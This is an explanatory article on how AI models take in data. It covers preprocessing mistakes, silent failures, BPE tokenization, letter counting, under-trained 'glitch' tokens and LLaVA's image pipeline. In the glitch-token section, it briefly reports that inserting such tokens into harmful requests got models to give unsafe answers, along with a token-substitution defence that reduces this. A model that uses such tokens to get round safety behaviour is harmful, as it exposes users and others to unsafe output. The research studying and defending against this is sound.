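# What data an AI model can take in, and how preprocessing extends it

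## What it means for a model to have an input format

An AI model accepts data only in the form that its developers built and trained it for. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound or a heart trace, and most models take only a few of them. Developers choose which ones a model takes, and that choice reveals little about how capable the model is. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs of recent open models. Google's Gemma-4-31B, for example, takes text, images and video but no sound, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B takes sound as well.

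A model's input format is the exact form in which it accepts data: the shape, units, value range and vocabulary. Raw data rarely has this form, so other software has to convert it, in a process called preprocessing. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps for a phone app that classifies photographs. The app captures an image, extracts the red, green and blue values, resizes the picture to the model's input size, converts the numbers to the right range and then runs the model. A mistake in any of these steps can stop the program, but it is more worrying for safety when the program keeps running and produces normal-looking answers from incorrectly prepared input.

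### Arrays and embeddings

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations on arrays of numbers. Programmers call such an array a tensor, which *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) defines as a multi-dimensional matrix of elements with some data type. A tensor's shape is the number of elements along each dimension. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has the shape 224 × 224 × 3, because each pixel has separate numbers for red, green and blue. The tensor therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

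A simple layer of a network takes a list *x* of *n* numbers and computes

max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights with *n* columns, *b* is a list of constants, and the maximum replaces every negative result with zero. The next layer does the same to the result. Training adjusts the numbers in *W* and *b* until the outputs on the training examples come close to the desired ones. After that the developers usually freeze the numbers, and the network runs the same multiplications and additions on whatever array comes in.

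To turn text into numbers, software first cuts it into tokens, usually pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per token, called the token's embedding. Training sets the numbers in the table, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. A language model can take a sequence of any length up to some maximum, but every embedding must have the same fixed length. Since the model's arithmetic runs on embeddings and not on letters, it would run just as well on lists of numbers that came from a photograph.

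### The hard limit and the soft limit

The hard limit on a model's input is its shape. A table with *n* columns cannot multiply a list of *n* + 1 numbers, so an array of the wrong shape stops the program. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) describes how a single misshapen input can end a long training run and waste the computation up to that point. *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (2019) reproduces a typical error message from TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks: the program cannot feed an array of shape (64, 64, 3) into a slot of shape (?, 64, 64, 3). The slot was for a stack of any number of images, but the programmer had supplied a single complete image that was not in a stack.

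The soft limit concerns what the numbers mean. A network processes any array of the right shape, because its arithmetic is the same whether the numbers stand for degrees or colours. The numbers get their meaning from training, and only within the range of values that the training data covered.

Take a toy model with a single input, body temperature in degrees Celsius, and a single output, the probability of fever. Suppose that its developers trained it on readings between 35 and 42 and arrived at

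*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*x* − 38))).

The formula gives about 0.02 for a healthy 37.0 °C and 0.9997 for 40 °C. If the thermometer is replaced with one that reports in Fahrenheit, the same healthy patient's temperature comes in as 98.6. The input still has the right shape, a single number, so no error appears. But the exponent becomes −242.4, and *p* is so close to 1 that an ordinary computer rounds it to exactly 1. The healthy patient now has a higher fever score than the sickest patient in the training data.

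Larger networks can go wrong in much the same way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, for two-layer networks built from the max(0, ·) step above, the output outside the training range quickly approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. Deeper and wider networks behaved the same way in experiments. A line that slopes upwards keeps rising, so networks of this type can give arbitrarily high-confidence predictions far from their data, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) recounts from earlier work. These proofs do not automatically apply to the smoother functions in many current models, but the same paper measured a network with one such function and found that its output also diverged in both directions. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence that the input made sense.

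A range check would catch the Fahrenheit reading, because nobody has a body temperature of 98.6 °C. But it would miss an image whose red and blue channels are swapped, because every number in the array is still a valid brightness. This mix-up is easy to make. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) reports that some image models need the order red-green-blue and others blue-green-red, and OpenCV, a widely used image library, decodes to blue-green-red by default.

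Qiu and colleagues measured how much such mistakes reduce accuracy by introducing them one at a time into phone apps that classify images. Swapped channels lowered accuracy by 7–19%. A wrong value range lowered it by up to 20%. For example, if a network takes black as −1 and white as 1, but the app supplies black as 0, the picture is washed out. Rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 21–39%, even though developers had trained most of these models on randomly rotated and flipped pictures. A different resizing method lowered it by only 1–3%. None of the mistakes raised a run-time error. The effect also depends on the task. Models that locate objects in a picture lost at most 4% from wrong channels or a wrong range, which would be hard to notice in daily use.

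### Three routes to a new modality

Developers who want a model to handle a kind of data that its input interface doesn't accept can change the data, attach a component to the model, or train a different model.

Conversion changes the data. For example, a speech recogniser transcribes a recording, and a language model takes the text. *Socratic Models* (2022) extended this idea by linking separately trained models through language alone, with no further training. Conversion takes few resources, and developers can replace either part without changing the other. But it loses everything the new form can't hold, such as tone of voice in a transcript, and the transcript doesn't mark which words are wrong. How much this matters in practice is not settled. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared conversion with a model that takes audio directly. On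 a scale from 0 to 1, the audio model's answers scored 0.058 higher on average across seven noise levels, and 0.112 higher under severe noise. The paper tested only one audio model and calls the result preliminary. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested two other audio models and found that conversion did better in background noise.

The second option is to add an encoder, a trained network that turns raw data of one modality into embeddings. A connector, also called a projector, then maps these into the embedding space of the language model. This takes paired training data, such as images with captions, but the developers can leave the language model frozen. An and colleagues describe the training as simple but say it limits how well the parts can work together, because a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the language task. Detail can also get lost in the connector. *Lost in Embeddings*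 (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared images' nearest neighbours before and after the connector. About half of these neighbours changed in two models, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. Such a change is not always a loss, since Qwen2.5-VL's embeddings were better for finding similar birds after the connector than before it. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives a clearer example of an error, in which a speaker asked for rap music. The model with the audio encoder correctly identified a request to play music but gave the genre as "rock". The competing system's transcript had the right word.

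Joint training means training one model on several modalities together instead of attaching an encoder afterwards. Its drawback is that developers cannot start from a finished language model. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to study how different designs and mixtures of training data improve with size and computation. A smaller experiment in the same paper compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up on captioned images, and up to 1 trillion on plain text and documents that mix text with pictures. In the main study, they found no inherent advantage in a separate image encoder when everything starts from scratch, and the models without one trained faster and used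 less memory. Most of the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so these results may not hold for the largest models.

Joint training has its own drawbacks. The models in that study took images at 224 by 224 pixels, and higher-resolution images would have produced many more tokens. An and colleagues add that modalities can compete with each other during training, and that designs that convert images into a fixed vocabulary of tokens lose information through rounding. They also show that many current open models combine the approaches, keeping a separate vision encoder but training it along with the language model.

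### Silent and loud failure

In a loud failure, the system reports an error or refuses because it cannot use the input. In a silent failure, input is lost, damaged or absent, and the system answers as if nothing were wrong. Programmers make a similar distinction. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crashes, which leave error messages that a tool can capture, from silent bugs, which produce wrong results without any immediate symptom. To find a silent bug, someone has to work out the correct result and compare it with the actual one.

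Breaking the hard limit usually causes an error, while breaking the soft limit usually causes a silent failure, and developers can accidentally turn the first into the second. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined 415 bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and found that developers had fixed 59 of them by changing the dimensions of the data, including 11 by resizing it. One typical fix shrinks an image from 190 × 150 to 150 × 150 pixels. This removes the error, but the image loses about a fifth of its pixels and is squashed along one side.

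Input can go missing at several points between the user and the answer:

- At upload, the file may not reach the system at all, or only part of it may, while the user's question goes through.
- During file parsing, the software that opens the file may skip content or decode it differently from the software used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) shows that common image libraries produce slightly different arrays from the same JPEG file, and that switching libraries after training lowers accuracy.
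- Resizing can blur small print until nobody could read it, and truncation cuts off whatever exceeds the maximum length.
- In encoding, the step from data to embeddings, a detail can drop out while the gist survives, as the rap music did.
- Finally, the data can arrive intact and have no effect on the answer, because the model disregards it.

Disregard counts as a loss of input because it leaves the user no better off than if the file had never arrived. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studied it with 83 altered images for which one model's answers had barely changed. For each of six models, a simple classifier reading only the vision encoder's output could tell altered from unaltered images 72–79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The encoders had registered the alterations, yet the models' answers seldom changed. The researchers chose these images because they showed the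 problem, so the figures don't measure how common it is. Zhou, Zhang and Wang come closer to measuring that in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step, and a substantial share of the answers stayed the same to the end and still earned credit. The problem also occurs with sound. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a test of 12 audio models on recordings in which the words contradicted the tone of voice, and the models followed the words 64% of the time.

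A model usually cannot detect by itself that data has been lost, because it receives only what the pipeline delivers. If a fault replaces a photograph with zeros, the model gets the same array it would get from a photograph of a dark room, and it has no original to compare it with. The pipeline can detect that the file failed to load and pass a notice to the model.

Even an outside examiner needs something to compare against. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent access to vision models, most of which had a fault in their image preparation, their stored weights or the reading of their outputs. The agent declared 12 of 162 faulty models sound, and all 12 lacked a trustworthy record of their normal internal values. When the researchers supplied such a record for one type of model, the agent missed none of 12 faults, compared with 4 without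 it. Most of the missed faults were in the weights, not the images, so the result applies to lost input only by analogy. Qiu and colleagues use the same idea in a method that applies to input directly. They run the same data through a second pipeline known to be correct and check, step by step, where the two sets of numbers start to differ.

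## How tokenization limits what a language model can read

Language models work natively with text, but even text needs preprocessing. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and passes on only each token's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, so the model never receives the letters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, for example, describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens that extends GPT-4o's.

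A language model has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly. Its vocabulary can also contain tokens that almost never appeared in its training data, and the model may respond to these as if the user had typed something else.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation models, which at the time usually had vocabularies of only 30,000–50,000 words and could not translate any others. The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the developers choose.

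The paper includes a short program that runs on a toy corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). If "_" marks the end of a word, the corpus is 95 symbols long and uses 11 different symbols. The pair *e* + *s* occurs 9 times, 6 times in "newest" and 3 times in "widest". Two other pairs, *s* + *t* and *t* + _, are just as frequent, and the program takes whichever it met first. Ten merges give the following:

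| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries, and the corpus has shrunk from 95 symbols to 28. "Newest" is a single token, while the rarer "widest" takes three (wi, d, est_). To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurred in the corpus, but the program can build it from two pieces that occur there, low and est_.

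Real vocabularies come from far more text, and they differ a lot. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* takes between 4 and 9 tokens depending on the tokenizer, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that "Infrastructure" is a single token in the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model from Alibaba with 248,320 vocabulary entries. A space before a string can also change how it is split. The GPT-2 tokenizer has "rawdownload" as one token, but splits the same string into " raw" and "download" when a space comes before it, according to a comment under Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023).

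Numbers are also split into tokens. According to another comment there, cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has 1,110 tokens made only of digits, one for every string of one, two or three digits. The number 1234567 therefore needs at least three tokens, for example 123, 456 and 7. These pieces don't line up with the millions and thousands in 1,234,567, so the model has to learn place value from groups that shift with the length of the number. Some developers avoid this by splitting every number into single digits, which makes the input longer.

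### Counting letters

In 2024, people often made fun of language models by asking them how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry". Suppose a tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry". The model receives two numbers, which don't show that the first token contains one *r* and the second contains two. A person would have the same difficulty counting the strokes in a Chinese character they knew only by its dictionary number.

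Models can get around this in a few ways. They can memorise spellings from training text, which includes words spelled out letter by letter and related words that the tokenizer cuts in different places. They can also write a word out one letter at a time before counting, so that each token stands for one letter. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) notes that models nonetheless struggle to insert, delete or extract single letters. A model with access to a programming tool can also run code. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, point out that the strawberry question amounts to a single Python command, count('r', 'strawberry'), though the model still has to copy the word correctly.

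Uzan and Pinter measured how well models do without such tools. They tested seven models, all released before 2025, on questions built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 89% of the time. The models did much worse on questions about position, finding the last occurrence of a letter only 32% of the time.

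The same study suggests that tokenization does not fully explain the counting errors. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between counting a letter correctly and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05, averaged over the models. The correlation with the number of times the letter appeared was −0.31, so errors were more strongly associated with repeated letters than with additional tokens. Tokenization mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. They succeeded less often when the token containing it was longer.

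Test scores may overstate how well small models count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", whatever the word. On a test in which most letters occur once, a model could score well this way without counting. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B, the smallest open model in CharBench, scored 72% there, since its accuracy fell sharply as the true count rose.

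These results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by late 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. It also shows mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini on variations, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra *r*, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many Rs* (2026) reports that the official ChatGPT account announced on 28 April 2026 that ChatGPT could now count the *r*s in "strawberry", and that users soon found it still got "cranberry" wrong. But people went looking for these mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and newer models have come out since.

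In the most recent systematic study, Tang and colleagues tested ten open models on every token in their vocabularies. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models gave short answers, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off. The models passed all three tests on 80–88% of their tokens. This result shows that models have memorised the spelling of most of their vocabulary, although counting the characters of one token is easier than finding every *r* in a long word.

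### Tokens that the model hardly saw in training

The toy corpus also shows how a token can be in the vocabulary but missing from training. BPE keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary. After the ten merges, "new" has its own entry, but BPE has merged every "new" in the corpus into "newest_". 12 of the 21 entries no longer occur anywhere in the tokenized corpus. A model trained on it would never adjust the embedding of "new". If a user then typed "newer", the tokenizer would produce new + e + r + _, and the embedding for "new" would still be more or less random.

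In practice the mismatch is often worse, because developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the consequences by accident. They had clustered the embeddings of GPT models and were looking up the token closest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (both with a leading space).

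When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model gave evasive answers such as "I can't hear you", spelled out unrelated words, or insulted the user. The researchers asked that model to repeat all 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the ones it had failed to repeat, which left 374 problematic tokens. Many of these were harmless fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", but about 133 caused strange behaviour. ChatGPT had stopped showing the problem by 14 February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

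An answer like "distribute" is a failure that produces no error message. The model never learned what the token means, but the token's embedding still has the right length.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strings came from sources such as online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, which OpenAI had used for the tokenizer but largely left out of the training data. One such string is " davidjl", which GPT-4 repeated as "jndl" or "JDL". *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) traces it to a probable source, a Reddit user called davidjl123 who had posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together. A name repeated that often can get its own token, even though almost nobody outside the forum writes it.

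Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found good evidence for this explanation by comparing models that share a tokenizer. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed that only 10 of the 993 most suspicious tokens were under-trained. OLMo v1.7 was trained on different data, and they confirmed 178 out of 993. Very little text can be enough to create a bad token. They traced several long tokens in the programming model StarCoder2 to a single document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be.

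### How to find them

Land and Bartolo's method looks for traces that a lack of training leaves in the model's numbers. When a token appears in the input, the training step adjusts its embedding. When it doesn't, the only thing that usually changes the embedding is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by a fraction *d*, then after *T* steps without the token its embedding has

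(1 − *d*)^*T*

of its original length. With *d* = 0.00001 and *T* = 500,000, for example, less than 1% is left. An unusually short embedding is therefore a sign that the token was rare or absent.

This doesn't work for models that use the same table of embeddings for input and output, because every training step changes the output side. At each step, training makes the correct next token more likely and all others less likely, so tokens that are never correct get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo took tokens that they knew to be unused, averaged their vectors into a reference *u*, and computed for every other token's vector *e*

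1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖).

This is 0 if *e* points in the same direction as *u*, so a low value is suspicious.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. To check what this shortlist missed, they also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo. This found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were on the shortlist, which required testing only a fiftieth as many tokens. In most of the models, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

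### Under-trained tokens in newer models

Newer vocabularies have the same problem with different strings. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models have tokens from Chinese spam, some of which GPT-4o cannot explain. Willison (2025) recounts in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models confused the token " Nameeee" with emoji or a mathematical expression.

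OpenAI doesn't publish the embeddings of its main models, but Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) studied them indirectly through the open gpt-oss models, which share their tokenizer with GPT-5. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very short embeddings and probably never occurred in training. Most of these are reserved entries or bytes that rarely occur in normal text, so they should be harmless. But other tokens confused GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The embedding seems to have carried the word's rough meaning but not its spelling.

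Tang and colleagues found that 12–19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one of their three tests, much higher figures than Land and Bartolo report. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 bad tokens for Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this gap probably comes from how they define a bad token. Tang and colleagues count a token as a failure if the model miscounts its characters by even one, while Land and Bartolo include it only if the model can hardly produce it at all.

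Their tests of practical effects are more informative. One model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. Across five models, an average of 70.7% of the affected tokens caused a mistake in at least one of three ordinary tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing a name in program code. When the researchers inserted such tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests.

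The remedy changes the input, not the model. For each bad token, a program searches in advance for other tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles well, then substitutes them whenever the bad token comes up. This fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average and lowered the share of unsafe answers to 6.1%. Since the text stayed the same, most of the earlier unsafe answers must have come from how the tokenizer had split it. However, the substitutions only work for one version of one model, and about 5% of the bad tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no alternative spelling.

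There is less evidence about the strongest closed models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only a forum bug report for the first and a blog post for the second. In the post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), Hruss typed "see the below" and a dash with nothing after it, and Claude responded as if more text had followed. Hruss thinks the model was continuing an unfinished prompt, which has nothing to do with under-trained tokens.

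### Models without a fixed vocabulary

A more radical solution is to give the model raw bytes. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and an English letter takes one byte. The model gets plenty of training on every byte that is common in text. A misspelled word also differs from the correct one by only a byte or two, whereas a tokenizer may split it into entirely different pieces. ByT5, a Google model from 2021, worked this way.

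The disadvantage of reading bytes instead of tokens is that the input gets longer. If a token covers four bytes on average, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 4,000 bytes, and the network must do calculations at four times as many positions. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, also compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows sixteenfold. Land and Bartolo note that byte input usually makes models significantly slower, and that designs to compensate for this were not widely used by 2024.

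Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduce the cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. The boundaries depend on how hard the next byte is to predict, which they measure by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*b*) log₂ *p*(*b*),

where *p*(*b*) is the estimated probability that the next byte is *b*. After "strawberr" the next byte is almost certainly *y*, so the entropy is close to 0. After a space, if 16 letters were equally likely, it would be 4 bits. High entropy starts a new patch. The large network then runs once per patch, so predictable text takes fewer steps, and more of the computation goes to the parts that are hard to predict.

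Pagnoni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. They report that their byte-input design matches models with tokenizers at this scale, and that it is more robust and more efficient when answering. This would remove the main objection to byte input, but 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the developers evaluated their own design.

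H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries as the whole network trains, without a separate rule, so the chunks can adapt to the content. An encoder processes the raw input, a chunking layer compresses the result into fewer vectors for the main network, and another layer expands the output back to the original length for a decoder. As in the Byte Latent Transformer, the computation saved depends on how much the input can be compressed before it reaches the main network, and the encoder and decoder still process it at full length.

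Tokenizers remain the norm. All ten models that Tang and colleagues tested use BPE, including Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4. The main reason to keep tokenizers is that they shorten the input with little computation before it reaches the model. Models also probably wouldn't make much use of the letters if they had them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined ordinary models that received their text as single characters. The models handled this well, but they did so by reassembling the characters into words internally and working with those. These models were trained with a tokenizer, so a model trained on bytes from the start could behave differently. For existing models, smaller pieces solve only part of the problem. When Tang and colleagues replaced bad tokens in three models with single characters or bytes, this fixed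 only 48–54% of them, compared with 85–89% when they chose the best pieces for each token.

Developers can also prevent many bad tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, preparing text the same way at every stage, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, while developers can still change the vocabulary.

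## How a language model was given image input

Researchers usually give a language model image input by attaching a trained image encoder and a connector to it. They call the combination a vision-language model.

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a good example because its design is simple and its developers published the details. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which was built from two existing models, OpenAI's image model CLIP and the open chatbot model Vicuna. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, later that year. Both versions are far behind current models, but many newer models have the same structure. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) calls this structure popular and studies it in the Qwen-VL and Pixtral models.

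### One photograph in LLaVA-1.5

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog in a park, 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and asks which way the dog is facing. LLaVA-1.5 handles it in five steps:

1. Ordinary software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, 36 million numbers become 338,688.
2. The encoder cuts the small picture into 24 rows of 24 squares, called patches. Each of the 576 patches is 14 by 14 pixels and contains 588 numbers.
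3. The encoder, which is the image half of CLIP, turns each patch into an embedding. It is a transformer, so it also mixes information between patches. The embedding for a patch of brown fur can therefore reflect that the fur belongs to a dog.
4. The connector converts each of these embeddings to the length that the language model requires.
5. The program joins the 576 results to the embeddings of the words in the question, and the language model generates an answer one token at a time.

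The connector in the first LLaVA was a single table of weights *W*. If *Z* stands for the encoder's output, the language model received

*H* = *W* · *Z*.

LLaVA-1.5 has two such layers with a simple non-linear function between them, which improved its results. *Imp* (2024), which builds on this design, describes the output as vectors with the same dimensionality as the word embeddings. The 576 image embeddings don't correspond to any entries in the vocabulary, and the model processes them as if they were unfamiliar words.

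A photograph gets 576 embeddings whether it shows a blank wall or a newspaper page. The language model can't re-examine the image file, so its answer to a follow-up question about the dog's collar has to come from those same embeddings and from what it learned in training about what dogs usually wear.

### How CLIP learned to encode images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each produces a single embedding for its whole input. Training adjusts the networks so that an image and its own text get similar embeddings.

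In each training step, the networks process a batch of *N* images and their *N* texts, which form *N*² possible pairs. Training increases the similarity of the *N* real pairs and decreases that of the other *N*² − *N* (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). A batch of 4, for example, has 4 real pairs and 12 wrong ones. The similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) of image *i* and text *j* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the same measure Land and Bartolo used to compare tokens.

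The similarities then become probabilities. The probability that text *j* belongs to image *i* is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)/*τ*),

where *τ* is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. Say that a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of two others. With *τ* = 0.1, the correct caption gets a probability of about 0.79, and training adjusts both networks to bring this closer to 1. It does the same in the other direction, from texts to images. OpenAI had also tried training a network to predict the text from the image, and found matching four times as efficient.

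Under this objective, the encoder has to register a dog and a park to match the dog photograph to "our dog in the park". Registering which way the dog is facing doesn't help unless the batch contains another text that differs only in that respect, which must be rare with text from the internet.

### Teaching the language model to use the embeddings

CLIP's embeddings are initially meaningless to the language model, whose training only covered text. The LLaVA developers fixed this in two stages.

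In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze both CLIP and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images. The model received an image and a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusted *W* to make the tokens of the real caption more probable. They compare this to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model. When they skipped this stage, accuracy on a set of school science questions dropped from 90.9% to 85.8%.

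In the second stage, LLaVA's developers trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images, while CLIP stayed frozen. Writing that many examples by hand would have been expensive, so they used GPT-4 to write most of the text. Because the version they used accepted only text, they gave it human-written captions of each picture and the coordinates of the objects in it, instead of the picture itself. They asked it for conversations in the tone of an assistant that can see the image.

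LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples in the first stage of training and 665,000 in the second. According to *Contrastive Vision-Language Alignment Makes Efficient Instruction Learner* (2023), the first set came from LAION-CC-SBU, a larger collection of image-text pairs. The second set added questions from academic datasets, including some about text in images, and 40,000 conversations without images. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained few such questions. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors, which helps explain why many other groups copied the method.

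A model with a well-trained connector can still misinterpret an image. In one test, the first LLaVA received a photograph of a fridge that contained yogurt and, separately, strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it answered yes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the objects but not how they relate.

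Low resolution can also teach a model to make things up. Suppose a training example mentions the brand on a jar, but the label is only a smudge at 336 by 336 pixels. Training then rewards the model for naming a brand it can't read. The LLaVA-1.5 paper concludes that a model learns to hallucinate when enough of its training data describes details that aren't visible at its input resolution. It bases this on a significant drop in hallucinations when the developers raised the resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, even though the training data still contained some errors.

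The same paper shows that instructions can get a model to flag some unanswerable questions that it would otherwise try to answer. One of its tests uses photographs that visually impaired people took and asked questions about, and some of the photographs don't contain the answer. By default, LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 11.1% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 67.8% when the prompt told it to respond "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient.

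### Cross-attention and joint training

Flamingo, a model that DeepMind published in 2022, doesn't put image embeddings into the text sequence. Its developers inserted new layers between the existing layers of a frozen language model. In each new layer, every text position computes a weighted average of the image features, with more weight on the features that best match what that position needs. This operation is called cross-attention. The layer then adds the result to the text position's own numbers *x*:

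*x* + tanh(*α*) · *A*(*x*, *Z*),

where *A* is the weighted average and *α* is a number that starts at 0 and changes in training. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers have no effect at first, so the language model starts out exactly as good at text as it was before. Images also don't lengthen the text sequence. The disadvantage is that the new layers need a lot of training. IDEFICS, an open model of the Flamingo type with 80 billion parameters, trained on 353 million examples before fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 nonetheless did better on questions about text in images, at 58.2% against 30.9%, and on a broad test called MMBench, at 64.3% against 54.5%. This is a point in favour of the simpler connector, but the two models also had different language models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-attention.

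Joint training teaches one model text and images together instead of starting from a finished language model. Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, converts each image into tokens from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text, and trains one transformer from scratch on sequences that mix both kinds. The design is uniform, but it has the rounding losses that An and colleagues describe. Many jointly trained models from 2025 and 2026 avoid the fixed list by taking image patches directly or by training a separate encoder along with the rest. Joint training does not seem to make a model equally good at both kinds of input. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested vision-language models on the same five tasks in text and in pictures. Models usually do worse on the pictures, and the paper notes that this gap persists even in models that learned both from scratch. Across the models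 it examined, the text and picture versions of a task shared on average only 18% of the internal components involved.

### What resizing costs

Software usually has to shrink an image before any of these designs can process it. The effect is easiest to see with text. A letter-size page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,550 by 3,300 pixels. A lowercase *x* in ordinary 10-point print on this page is about 20 pixels high.

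Anthropic publishes the exact rule for its Claude models, which divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and use one token for each. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, an image of width *w* and height *h* costs

⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉

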